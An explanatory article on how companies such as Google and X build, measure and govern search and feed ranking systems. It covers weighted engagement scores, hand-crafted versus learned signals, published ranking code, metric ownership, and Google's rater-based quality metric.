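# How companies govern search and feed ranking systems that no single engineer fully understands

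## What a ranking system is and why no one person understands it

A ranking system is the software that chooses and orders what a user sees in search results or a social media feed. Google Search, Facebook's Feed and the For You page of X (formerly Twitter) each run on one. A ranking system that works without a query, such as the one behind a feed, is also called a recommender system. Ranking systems consist of many models and rules that separate teams build and keep changing, and nobody at the company can confidently predict how the whole system will respond to a given change.

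Companies still have to decide which changes to make, and they rely largely on measurement and procedure. Engineers choose a few metrics to represent success. They try a change in an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the changed system and compares them with users of the old one. Some companies also pay human raters to judge results against written guidelines. The company then decides whether to release the change to all users in a launch review, which may be a meeting or a fixed procedure. Following one request through the software helps show why companies govern this indirectly.

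### One feed request, stage by stage

Ranking systems usually narrow the pool of posts in stages, because a feed has about a second to load and no company can run its best models on every post in that time. Fast methods cut the pool down, and slower ones order what remains. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommender systems, describes this sequence of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking as the industry's common design for a decade. Outsiders can study X's system unusually closely because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the version that X released in September 2025.

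When a user opens For You, the software first collects about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, through a component that merges about 35 sources. Fixed rules then drop duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. Other components look up facts about each remaining post, such as whether its author has a paid verification badge and how closely the post matches the user's interests. Each of these facts is a signal, a measured or predicted quantity about an item, user or query that is used to calculate the ranking score.

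Next, a model estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions on the post, such as liking it or replying to it. Companies use "engagement" to mean recorded actions like these, along with clicks, shares and watch time. The software combines the 15 probabilities into one score and then adjusts it. Under the default settings in the released code, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from someone the user does not follow keeps about 56% of its score. If X has switched them on, four further filters remove posts that its language model, Grok, has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the software sorts the posts and inserts about twenty other modules among them, including advertisements and account suggestions.

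Other ranking systems have similar stages, though the numbers differ. On Explore, Instagram's page for discovering new posts, retrieval sources each pick hundreds of items out of billions, a light model ranks thousands of those, and a heavy model scores the best 100, according to Meta's engineering account. Rules applied at the end can, for instance, keep posts by the same author from appearing in a row. In Facebook's feed, a light model selects about 500 posts from a user's friends, groups and Pages for scoring, according to *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026.

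Bruce Clay's *How Google Works* (2016), a search marketing firm's notes on a talk by the Google ranking engineer Paul Haahr, outlines how Google answers a query. Google splits its index into groups of millions of pages. Its software finds the pages in each group that match the query, scores them and returns the best from each group. It then merges these lists, sorts the results and makes adjustments, for example for duplicates.

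### The score

In the feeds of X and Instagram, the core of the ranking is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that the user takes action i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. A weight can be negative, as when Instagram subtracts the probability that a user will ask to see less of something, or when X does the same for blocks, mutes and reports.

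Take two posts and two actions:

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

A wins if the weights are equal, but B wins by almost two to one if replies are weighted 5, even though the posts and predictions are the same. B overtakes A once the weight on replies passes 1.5. Real weights have been much higher. Bekavac and Mayer report that in documentation Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author engaged with the reply.

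Twitter published those weights separately from the ranking code. It adjusted them too often to store them in the code, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who commented on the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the 2025 release, all 30 weights default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere.

Engineers find good weights mostly by trial. Meta says Explore has "hundreds of tunable parameters", including the weights and the number of items to fetch from each source. One way to set them is Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries out settings on live users. Engineers specify which parameters it may vary, which metric it should raise and how far certain other metrics may fall. The search can take more than a month. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) finds that engineers still tune such pipeline parameters, and that the values are still the same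 for all users within a given product setting.

Companies ultimately judge changes to a product's ranking by a top-level measure called the north-star metric. A guardrail metric is one that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. The metric owner is the person or team responsible for a metric's definition and for judging changes that move it.

### Four kinds of ignorance

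In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Narayanan argues that outsiders exaggerate how hard these algorithms are to understand. He compares them to a car, whose maker keeps many details secret but whose working principle anyone can learn. Yet he also thinks that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. The two views are compatible because a person can know exactly how the software computes a score and still be unable to predict what a new weight will do to the feed. Four different gaps in knowledge prevent that prediction, and they need different remedies.

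One reason is size. X's 2025 release has roughly 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services, not counting the trained models or the live settings. Instagram uses more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) refers to thousands of signals for each person. Old parts also accumulate. X's 2025 update left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, although the new product no longer runs them. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that without a check for dead code, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

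Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022, wrote in March 2023, "Our 'algorithm' is overly complex & not fully understood internally," in a post quoted in Fortune's *Why does Elon Musk want you to game Twitter's algorithm* (2023). He had reason to criticize the old system, since he was promising a simpler one in the same post, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter will open source the code* also reports. The company had also let go of many engineers, so some of the missing understanding may have left with them.

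Facebook engineering director Eugene Zarashaw made a similar admission at a court hearing, The Intercept (2022) reported. He said that no single person could answer a question about where the company keeps user data, and that even a team would need significant effort. The question wasn't about ranking, but his answer suggests that size is the mildest of the four problems because a team can piece together what no single member knows.

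A team cannot piece together a full understanding of the learned parts, because nobody has the missing knowledge. Engineers write the training procedure, which then produces the model's internal logic from records of past behaviour. Haahr said of RankBrain, a machine-learning component of Google Search: "We understand how it works but not as much what it's doing." In 2017 he wrote that problems of explaining AI were coming up "at work every day", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017).

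Narayanan gives the example of matrix factorisation, the method behind the best entries in a prize contest that Netflix opened in 2006. It uses only ratings to infer attributes that films have and viewers like. One attribute may correspond to comedy, but the algorithm does not name them, and it can pick up attributes that nobody asked for. Some Black users of Netflix later complained that the service seemed to choose thumbnails by race. Netflix answered that it does not ask for users' race, but viewing history can carry much the same information.

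A ranking system with fewer parts can be harder to understand. X published a rewritten system in January 2026 and reports that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules (X, 2026). A single large model now predicts engagement from the user's history. The company says this makes its data pipelines much simpler, but it also moves more of the ranking into a model that engineers cannot read. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) similarly proposes one model for retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking, three stages that companies usually build and train separately.

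Ranking systems are also hard to understand because parts that work well alone change each other's behaviour. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and eight other Google engineers, is the standard account of this problem, which it sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper explains that when a model learns from many inputs at once, a shift in the values of one input may change the importance the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the training data or a learning setting.

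Fixing an error in one part of a ranking system can make the results worse. Suppose that a spam score has run too high for years and the ranking model has learned to discount it. If the team that owns the score fixes the error, the ranking model will go on discounting the score, and more spam will get through. Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. The owners then cannot tell what their next update will break. They add that improving one model in a group can make the group's combined accuracy worse if the improved model's remaining errors now coincide with those of the other models.

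The paper draws on experience at Google and does not measure how often any of this happens, but ranking systems do have the structure it describes. Engineers train Explore's light model to predict which items the heavy model will rank highest, so a change to the heavy model alters what the light one should learn. At Facebook, boosts for engaging posts sometimes canceled out the automatic demotion of harmful ones, according to internal documents covered in BloombergQuint's *How Facebook Algorithms Can Fight Over Your Feed*. Designers can limit such effects to some extent. X's new model, for example, scores each post independently of the other candidates.

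An engineer who understood every line of code and every model would still have one last gap in understanding, because users and publishers respond to the ranking and the software then learns from their responses. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 2 to 4. Narayanan argued that their audience could have grown by less or more than the two- to fourfold gain many readers inferred, because a score affects reach only through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm.

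A simulation in his longer essay shows how unevenly the loop can respond to changes. Reducing users' chance of noticing a post by 10% barely changed how far it spread, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. The model is simplified, and he attaches no importance to the exact figures. Publishers' reactions are even harder to simulate. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that some European political parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to suit its algorithm. A/B tests are poorly suited to detecting such reactions in advance, because a party or newspaper has little reason to change course while only a small share of its audience sees the new ranking.

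### Why a metric stops tracking its goal

Companies usually want their ranking to achieve something broad and long-term, such as users who are still glad to come back next year. No one can measure that for a single post, so companies use a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome they want. In feeds, the proxy is mostly engagement. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target.

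Selection is part of the reason. We can write the metric as m = v + e, where v is a post's real value to the user and e is everything else that raises the number, such as a misleading headline. Across all posts, m may be a fair guide to v, but a ranking system shows people the top of the list, and posts get there by having a high v, a high e or both. If v and e are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of a top post's lead in the metric comes from e. Value still rises with the metric in this case, but only half as fast. It can fall if the qualities in e are themselves harmful.

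The other part is that publishers adapt. Once they learn what the ranking rewards, they produce more of it, and e is often easier to produce than v. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them. According to Narayanan, this made clickbait thumbnails ubiquitous, and YouTube switched to expected watch time. The spread of clickbait was an unintended objective, an outcome that the system in effect optimizes for although nobody chose it as a goal. A new proxy has its own gap. TikTok gives weight to whether a viewer finishes a video, and Narayanan suspects this helps explain why clips of under 15 seconds did so well there, since short videos are easier to finish.

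Metrics that seem closer to the real goal can also mislead. Google's main measure for search was relevance, meaning whether a page usefully answers the query. According to Bruce Clay's notes on Haahr's talk, that measure kept rising between 2009 and 2011 while complaints about low-quality results multiplied. The cause was content farms, sites that mass-produce cheap pages to match popular searches. Their pages counted as relevant despite their low quality. Google learned of the problem from the complaints, concluded that it had not been measuring what it needed to, and developed a separate metric for quality.

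## Choosing how much of the ranking to keep readable

A company that builds a ranking system has to decide how much of the score its engineers should be able to read. The engineers can assemble the score from parts that a person can inspect and adjust, such as a measure of how many pages link to a site, or they can train a large model to produce it from records of past behaviour. Google Search began near the first extreme and X's feed has moved towards the second, although both companies mix the two methods. When a result is bad, engineers can look for the readable part that caused it and change that part, but if a learned model caused it, they usually have to retrain the model or write a rule that overrides it.

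### Google's hand-built signals

Much of what outsiders know about Google's design comes from the antitrust case the US government brought in 2020 over the company's search business. In early 2025, the Google engineers Hyung-Jin Kim and Pandu Nayak explained the ranking to an expert in the case in two calls, with Google's trial lawyers on the line. Notes of the calls became court exhibits. Kim said that engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal except the learned components RankBrain and DeepRank, according to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

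To make such a signal, an engineer takes a raw measurement and chooses a curve that converts it into a score. One option is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

The score stays near 0 while x is well below the threshold t, rises fastest around t and levels off near 1. The number k sets how steep the rise is. In the extreme case, engineers look at the data and pick t themselves. For most signals they run a regression, a statistical method for finding the best-fitting values, on data such as page content, user clicks and labels from human raters. Even the hand-crafted signals are therefore partly learned, but each is a curve with a few numbers that an engineer can read and change.

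Kim called three signals fundamental: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and clicks, which historically meant how long users stayed on the page before returning to the results. Google combines them into a topicality score, T*, which estimates how relevant the page is to the query. A separate score, Q*, estimates how trustworthy the page is and mostly stays the same across queries.

Google uses more than 100 raw signals, Nayak said in the second call, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). It groups them into top-level signals, each of which is a weighted sum of logarithms:

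S = a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ + … + aₙ log xₙ

Here xᵢ is a raw signal and aᵢ is its weight. Because of the logarithm, doubling a raw signal adds the same amount to S whatever its starting value, so a page with a million links does not dominate the ranking. Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, meaning a higher value always moves a page in the same direction. An engineer who adjusts a signal therefore knows which way the affected pages will move, though not necessarily how far.

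This form also makes it easy to explain why one page ranks above another. Suppose S = log₂x₁ + 2 log₂x₂, where page A has raw signals x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 4, and page B has x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 2. A scores 3 + 4 = 7 and B scores 4 + 2 = 6. B is ahead by 1 on the first signal and A by 2 on the second, so A's lead comes entirely from the second signal.

Google's engineers have a debugger that makes such comparisons for real results. During the call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass", the name and university of the expert he was talking to, and opened the debugger. One part showed how the software had interpreted the query, for instance by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". Another listed the ten results with their scores on every top-level signal and their totals. Engineers can select any two results and see where the scores differ.

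Google built its ranking this way mainly so that engineers could repair it. Nayak, who led work on search quality, told the court in October 2023 that Google had for years held a "deeply philosophical position" that it must understand its systems in detail. Things "reliably" went wrong, he said, and engineers then needed to find the cause in the system (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). Kim gave the same reason in 2025, and added that after bad publicity, engineers can change how a signal treats unusual cases. In one such case that Nayak mentioned, people reported that a Holocaust denier's page came first for the query "did the Holocaust occur", and Google changed the ranking so that reliable pages appeared first.

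Readable signals can still be wrong. An early Google signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google showed it. Users tend to click the first link partly because it is first, so the signal favoured pages already at the top and would have kept them there. A Google engineer wrote a version that corrected for position. Anyone could have read the original formula without noticing the flaw, but once someone noticed it, they could see from the formula what to change.

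Hand-crafting also takes a lot of work. According to Kim, Google developed its topicality score continuously from its creation until about 2020. A debugger only explains the results of one search today and cannot predict how publishers will respond to the ranking.

### Learned models in a readable frame

Google accepted less readable models because they made search better. RankBrain, launched in 2015, represents words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If it has learned that a page answers one query, it can infer that the page also answers a query that differs only by a synonym, without an engineer having to think of the synonym and write a rule for it.

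RankBrain ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same query. DeepRank uses BERT, a language model Google researchers published in 2018, and takes word order into account. Nayak gave the example of the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". The older ranking returned a page about filling prescriptions, while with DeepRank, Google returned one about whether a friend or relative can pick them up. He told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that RankBrain was the biggest single improvement in search quality he could remember, and that DeepRank was the biggest since.

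Nayak was wary of giving these models control. In the afternoon session of the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), the Justice Department lawyer Kenneth Dintzer showed him an internal Google presentation from 2019, which stated that Google was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning because it was "still a black box". Nayak agreed, saying that letting such a system run the whole ranking from end to end would be risky for any company and would make ranking very hard to control.

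Dintzer also asked what DeepRank had learned. Nayak was confident that it had learned something about both language and the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" about either. If the head of search quality could not be more specific, his engineers would presumably have struggled to predict where the model would fail.

Google uses the learned models' outputs as extra signals. The ranking function weighs them against each other and against traditional signals such as page quality, which Nayak said gives Google "a modicum of control". Most of the learned models also run late in the process. Traditional algorithms do most of the cutting from tens of thousands of matching pages to several hundred, and RankBrain rescores only the top 20 or 30. A learned model that runs this late can put good pages in the wrong order, but it cannot bring back a page that earlier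 stages rejected.

Google set that limit partly because RankBrain took too much computing to run on hundreds of pages, so the protection it gives could weaken as computing gets cheaper. Google had already made one exception by 2023 with RankEmbed, another learned model, which retrieves pages itself by finding those close in meaning to the query.

Engineers can also try to make the learned part more readable. Kim said that a system called eDeepRank breaks signals based on a language model into components to make them more transparent, though he did not know much about the details. Nayak told the expert that Google had decomposed DeepRank's signals into ones that resembled Google's traditional signals. Combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones gave better results, according to notes that the US Department of Justice published. In that case, at least, Google gained some readability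 without giving up accuracy. The gain is limited, though, because an engineer could see that the model had rated a page highly on one component but not why it had done so.

The balance was already shifting when Nayak testified. He said DeepRank was taking over more and more of RankBrain's work. By January 2025 Google was rethinking its search software "from the ground-up", with large language models playing a bigger role in retrieval, ranking and the display of results. So Google had begun to reconsider the readable design that Kim and Nayak described. One constraint was how long large language models take to run.

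### X's learned ranker

X made a more radical change. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, engineers had defined hundreds of features by hand for the version of the feed algorithm that Twitter published in 2023, such as whether a post contained images, how many followers its author had and when the author posted it. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November, according to Social Media Today.

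X replaced them with Phoenix, a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The company's engineers adapted the code from Grok-1, a model that Musk's AI company xAI had released openly. Engineers no longer pick out signals that might matter, such as images or follower counts. The model learns from users' histories what predicts actions such as replying to a post, pausing over it or blocking its author.

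An engineer who thinks the feed shows too many images therefore has no image feature to turn down. The engineer can instead change the training data, change how much each predicted action counts, or add a rule outside the model. X still uses such rules. Its documentation describes a component that lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and another that adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Code quoted in Mintlify's *Scoring and Ranking* ignores the predicted chance of a video view unless the video exceeds a minimum length, which keeps short looping clips from getting artificially high scores. Someone at X evidently expected the learned predictions to inflate those scores and corrected for it by hand, so calling the system "purely AI" is an exaggeration.

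On X, as on Instagram's Explore page, engineers still set the weights on the model's predictions. Google's score is also partly a weighted sum, but an engineer learns more from taking it apart. With the debugger, the engineer may be able to trace the gap between two pages to links, wording or page quality. On X, an engineer can see that the model predicted more replies for the higher-ranked post, but can find out little about why.

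### Accuracy against repair

The arguments for the learned design are that it ranks more accurately and leaves less to maintain. Google's experience supports the first, since its two biggest improvements in years came from learned models. X supports the second by reporting simpler data pipelines, but it gives no figures on whether users got a better feed.

The main argument for the readable design is that engineers can more easily find and fix its problems. Kim contrasted it with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He said that Microsoft builds very complex systems with machine learning, that its engineers find it hard to know where to fix a problem, and that deep learning has made this worse. He considered readability a big advantage for Google. But Kim was describing a competitor's system in a call held for a lawsuit, and the notes cite no examples from inside Microsoft. Dintzer had asked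 Nayak about Microsoft's search software in 2023, and Nayak said that he had never worked there and could only guess at the details.

Nayak testified that Google led Bing by three or four points on Google's own measure of result quality, which was based on human raters' judgements. We can learn little about readability from that lead, because the companies differed in other ways. The Justice Department said that Google received 16 times as much data as its closest competitor (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*).

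Google also had reasons to stress how carefully it had built its ranking. In 2023, the government argued that Google had held back AI to protect its monopoly, and Google's executives replied that they had been cautious. By the 2025 calls, the dispute had turned to remedies, including whether Google should have to share search data with competitors. Kim said repeatedly that signals had taken years of work and would be easy to copy from such data. The 2019 presentation is better evidence than either account because Google's staff wrote it for colleagues before the lawsuit began. It shows that Google did limit its learned models because it could not see inside them, but it doesn't show how often readability led to a quicker or better repair.

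Learned models sometimes handle unusual cases better, too. Google shows a box with a helpline when a query suggests that someone is suicidal, and Kim said that getting it right took a huge amount of work on curves and thresholds. The software has to recognize a person in crisis without reacting to every query that contains the word "suicide", such as the name Suicide Girls. Nayak testified that a language model called MUM did this much better than the earlier classifier and doubled the coverage in seven languages. People still decided what the box should contain and when a query counts as a crisis. This example suggests using learned models to interpret what people write and readable rules to govern how the product responds.

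Nayak's point about copying shows why accuracy alone is not enough. He said a competitor could closely approximate Google's ranking without obtaining its signals, by training a deep learning model on Google's results. The copy might please most users, but it would also reproduce many of Google's mistakes, and its owners would have no list of signals to check for the cause.

### What published code tells outsiders

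When Twitter, now X, first published its code on March 31, 2023, it left out the trained models and the data behind them, which it could not release without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular tweet. Narayanan argued in his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute that data matters much more than code here. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

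Twitter withheld even the training code for most of the models that detect violations of its policies, because it worried that people would use the code to evade detection. Narayanan considered this a serious gap. Platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone, and the missing code would have helped show how Twitter did so.

He thought the most important disclosure was the list of weights for likes, replies and other actions. It suggested to him that Twitter did not predict whether a user would pause over a tweet. He welcomed this, because ranking by pauses promotes trashy posts that people stare at but would never share. X's 2026 documentation, however, lists pausing among the predicted actions. Readers of the code can tell that the model now predicts pausing, but they need its weight to know whether it has much effect on the feed.

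Readable code can also mislead. Before the 2023 release, NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's plan to open source the twitter algorithm won't solve anything* noted the concern that critics might take pieces of code out of context as signs of bias. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* recounts that readers then found code that counted how often the feed served tweets from specific groups of users, and Twitter deleted it. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann later wrote that earlier versions had revealed preferences for Musk's posts. Twitter mentioned only measurement when it described the deleted code. The counter itself does not show whether a company is counting a group's tweets to favour the group or to check that a change has not harmed it.

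Wiedemann is more persuasive about the new system, where any political preference could sit inside the trained model and reading the source code would not reveal it. He argues that a model that learns from attention will favour angry and populist posts, so Musk no longer needs to tell his programmers to favour them. He may be right, but nobody could check this from the January code.

Musk had promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to update it monthly with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Dataconomy reported that the January 2026 release left out the weights, the model's parameters and the training data, and that X gave "security reasons" for withholding the weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer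 scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said such releases give a pretense of transparency.

The next major update came four months later, in May, and changed 187 files, according to Bessi (2026) in *xAI*. X added code for placing advertisements and classifying posts, as well as a small trained model that outsiders can run. The model has two layers and shows engineers who want to build something similar how the stages fit together, but it does not reproduce the live feed. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the main program would not compile because it refers to more than sixty settings that X had left out, including the weights for likes and reports.

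X apparently published the scoring weights in August 2026, since an anonymous guide to the code, *What's missing* (2026), lists them in that month's release. According to the guide, X still withheld the live model's parameters, the instructions it gives to the AI that classifies posts, and the advertising auction, and X replaced several cutoffs for the severity of harmful content with the placeholder 9.99. If the guide is correct, outsiders again have the information that Narayanan found most useful in 2023, although the weights now apply to predictions from a model that nobody outside X can run.

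Even readable ranking code is of limited use without its settings. Kim said that leaked Google documents named parts of the company's ranking system but not the curves and thresholds, so a competitor could not have rebuilt the signals from the documents alone. With a learned design, even the full settings would leave much unexplained. Thickstun, quoted by Dataconomy, said that decisions are moving into neural networks, beyond the understanding of "even the internal engineers".

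## Choosing metrics and naming their owners

A company can decide in advance which measured results would make a ranking change acceptable, even when its engineers cannot predict what the change will do. The same test then applies whether an engineer has adjusted a readable curve or retrained a neural network. In a simpler system, engineers could judge a change by reading the code, but here they rely largely on metrics. A flawed metric is therefore a serious problem, because every team that works towards it builds the flaw into its part of the ranking.

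### Layers and owners

Companies layer their metrics because the outcomes they care about most change slowly. The top, or north-star, metric might be how often people still use the product months later. An engineer tuning one model cannot wait that long, so the team works on a proxy metric that responds within days, such as clicks or watch time. Some companies make a proxy their top metric, as Facebook did with Meaningful Social Interactions, a weighted count of comments, reshares and similar actions.

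Guardrail metrics limit what a team may sacrifice to reach its goal. The same metric can have different roles in different teams. For example, advertising revenue may be the goal of the team that sells advertisements and a guardrail for the team that ranks results.

Each metric also needs an owner, because even simple metrics involve choices. For instance, someone has to decide whether watch time includes a video that plays in a hidden browser tab. The owner writes down the definition and approves any change to it. Otherwise, a team could pass its tests by redefining the metric, or a change in counting could be mistaken for an improvement in the product.

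Owners also need to know when other teams' experiments affect their metric. *From Infrastructure to Culture* (Xu, Chen, Fernandez and colleagues, 2015) describes how LinkedIn handled this. The company was running more than 400 experiments at once, too many for one person to follow. It sorted its metrics into company-wide, product and feature tiers. Employees could follow a metric and were notified of the experiments that affected it most. An owner who is notified can ask the other team for an explanation or object to the launch.

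### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

An owner can define a metric precisely and still choose the wrong one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng, Frasca and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both metrics mattered to Bing's management, and judged by them alone, the bug was a large improvement. They rose because people who did not find what they wanted searched again, and because the ordinary results were so bad that people clicked on more advertisements.

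Splitting the first number into two parts shows what went wrong:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of searches that ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Suppose users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. If bad results push them to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises 10%, to 22. If some users also start to give up on the search engine, the average across all users might become 9.5 sessions with 2.32 queries in each. Total queries, used as a metric, would still be about 22, even though the company is losing visits.

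Queries per session is hard to interpret because it falls both when people find their answer sooner and when they give up. Sessions per user is a better guide, and Kohavi and colleagues recommended it as the main measure, because people tend to return to a search engine that has helped them. However, they found that running an experiment for longer does little to make the estimate more precise, so a team may need many more users to detect a small effect.

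Google's staff have run into a similar problem. Search Engine Roundtable quotes a search engineer there, who had set up experiments on these questions, warning that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions.

### How Google scores its results

Google's main measure of search quality is Information Satisfaction (IS), a score from 0 to 100 based on people's judgements. Google uses clicks as additional evidence. Google's Pandu Nayak told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that live experiments can be "extremely misleading" about the quality of pages, because users do want to click on clickbait. According to an internal presentation reproduced in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, ranking by clicks would also demote official pages and promote porn.

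To calculate IS, Google first takes samples of the queries that people type. Douglas Oard, a computer scientist who testified for the Justice Department, described two of these samples in *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). One has 15,000 queries, half of them rare. The other, which Google calls the covert set, has about 5,000 queries drawn at random. Google hides these queries from its engineers to keep them from tuning the ranking to the set, even by accident.

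Raters then score the results. Google has about 16,000 of them around the world, according to Nayak. They read about 160 pages of guidelines, take a test on them, and judge how relevant and reliable each result is. They score each result regardless of its position on the page, so Google can store the score and reuse it. An engineer who only reorders existing results needs no new ratings, so IS is an easy way to try out ideas. Side-by-side tests, in which raters compare two whole pages of results, need new judgements after every change.

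Finally, Google combines the scores. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, gives the weights for a version called IS4@5, which counts the top five positions. If the score is a weighted average, the formula for one query is:

IS = (r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + r₄/4 + r₅/5) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)

Here r₁ is the rating of the first result, r₂ the rating of the second, and so on. The first result accounts for about 44% of the score. Improving the results in positions 4 and 5 by 10 points each raises the score by 2 points, while the same improvement in positions 1 and 2 raises it by 6.6.

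These weights can hide real progress. Search features, such as images, videos or a direct answer, often hold the top positions, with ordinary web pages below them, so a team that makes the web pages much better may see little change in IS4@5. Google has another version that counts only the top five web pages, which would be more useful to that team. Part of an owner's job is to tell other teams which version suits which question.

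Google's staff also needed a sense of how much a one-point difference matters. They worked out that removing Wikipedia from the index, along with the pages that mention it, would lower Google's score by about half a point. The 3.9-point lead over Bing that Google measured in March 2022 was nearly eight times as large.

Google's rater guidelines effectively define the metric. Nayak called them "our product spec", and editing them changes what a good score means. Google says it added more detailed examples of misleading pages and hoaxes in 2017, and explained in 2020 when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry is useful. It publishes a change log, so outsiders can see how the definition has changed, which is rare for a metric this important.

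The search quality group sets its own yearly goals for IS and for a separate page quality score, including goals for markets such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The group also improves the ranking, so it has a conflict of interest. The covert set gives some protection against this because the engineers do not see the queries Google will use to test their work.

For years, Google had little proof that a higher IS made search more useful. Nayak said that his colleagues believed it "almost as an article of faith" until they compared changes in IS with growth in the use of search and found a roughly linear relationship. The analysts warned that this relationship might not hold outside the range they had tested, for instance if search became much worse. They used growth as a proxy for helpfulness, but frustrated users can also make extra queries, as the Bing bug showed, so it matters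 exactly what the analysts counted. Nayak spoke of people returning more often and for more tasks, which would be better evidence than a rise in queries alone.

### What the raters miss

Google's own documents list weaknesses in the ratings. According to one from 2018, quoted in Oard's exhibit, raters may not understand technical queries and cannot accurately judge how popular something is. Another, from 2021, adds that they sometimes undervalue fresh results because they do not know what was happening when the user searched. Oard pointed out in court that a rater might judge a query two weeks after someone typed it and cannot forget what has happened since. Raters are also adults, who may misread what a younger person is looking for.

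The samples are too small to show some patterns. The presentation that Search Engine Land reproduces gives the example of "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine). Click data showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" in the title too low for queries that began with "dr". The 15,000-query sample contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million. A team that looked only at IS would probably never have found the problem.

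Other errors come from decisions about how to run the ratings. Google shows raters all results as they would appear on a phone, although about a third of the queries in its comparison with Bing came from desktop computers. Bing had invested in features for larger screens, and raters may not have seen them properly. A 2020 Google document on side-by-side tests concluded that on desktop, "Google is comparable to Bing". Google had reason to focus on phones, but the choice made the gap between its ratings and Bing's an unreliable measure of how the two search engines compared on desktop.

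Averaging the judgements of more raters reduces random errors, such as one rater's bad guess, but doesn't remove errors that all the raters share. Google tries to catch shared errors with other measures, including live experiments that count how often users click a result and then stay on the page.

But those other measures depend partly on the ratings. Google's *Logging & Ranking*, an internal talk, explains that logs of user behaviour do not record whether a result was good. If someone clicks on three results, all three may have been bad. Google's engineers start with a small amount of "ground truth", such as rating data, and look for the behaviour that goes with good and bad results. If the raters are wrong about some type of page, Google could learn to misread clicks on those pages too.

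### Teaching to the test

Google uses the ratings to train its ranking as well as to grade it. Oard's exhibit lists six ranking components under the heading "Teaching to the Test". One is Navboost, which learns from past clicks and whose parameters Google sets to maximise IS ratings. Google fine-tunes RankBrain and DeepRank on rating data and trains a version of RankEmbed on ratings together with click logs. It also uses ratings to train how two smaller components feed into the ranking.

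Oard compared the effect of training and testing on the same measure to two driving schools, one American and one British. Each school's students do better on their own country's test, even if they are all equally good drivers. Similarly, Google's software learns to produce better results but also learns the peculiarities of IS. Bing cannot train on IS because Google keeps the details secret. Oard concluded that Google probably has "a somewhat inflated opinion of itself", and that Bing would too if it did the measuring. He called the effect a natural result of this practice and did not accuse Google of cheating.

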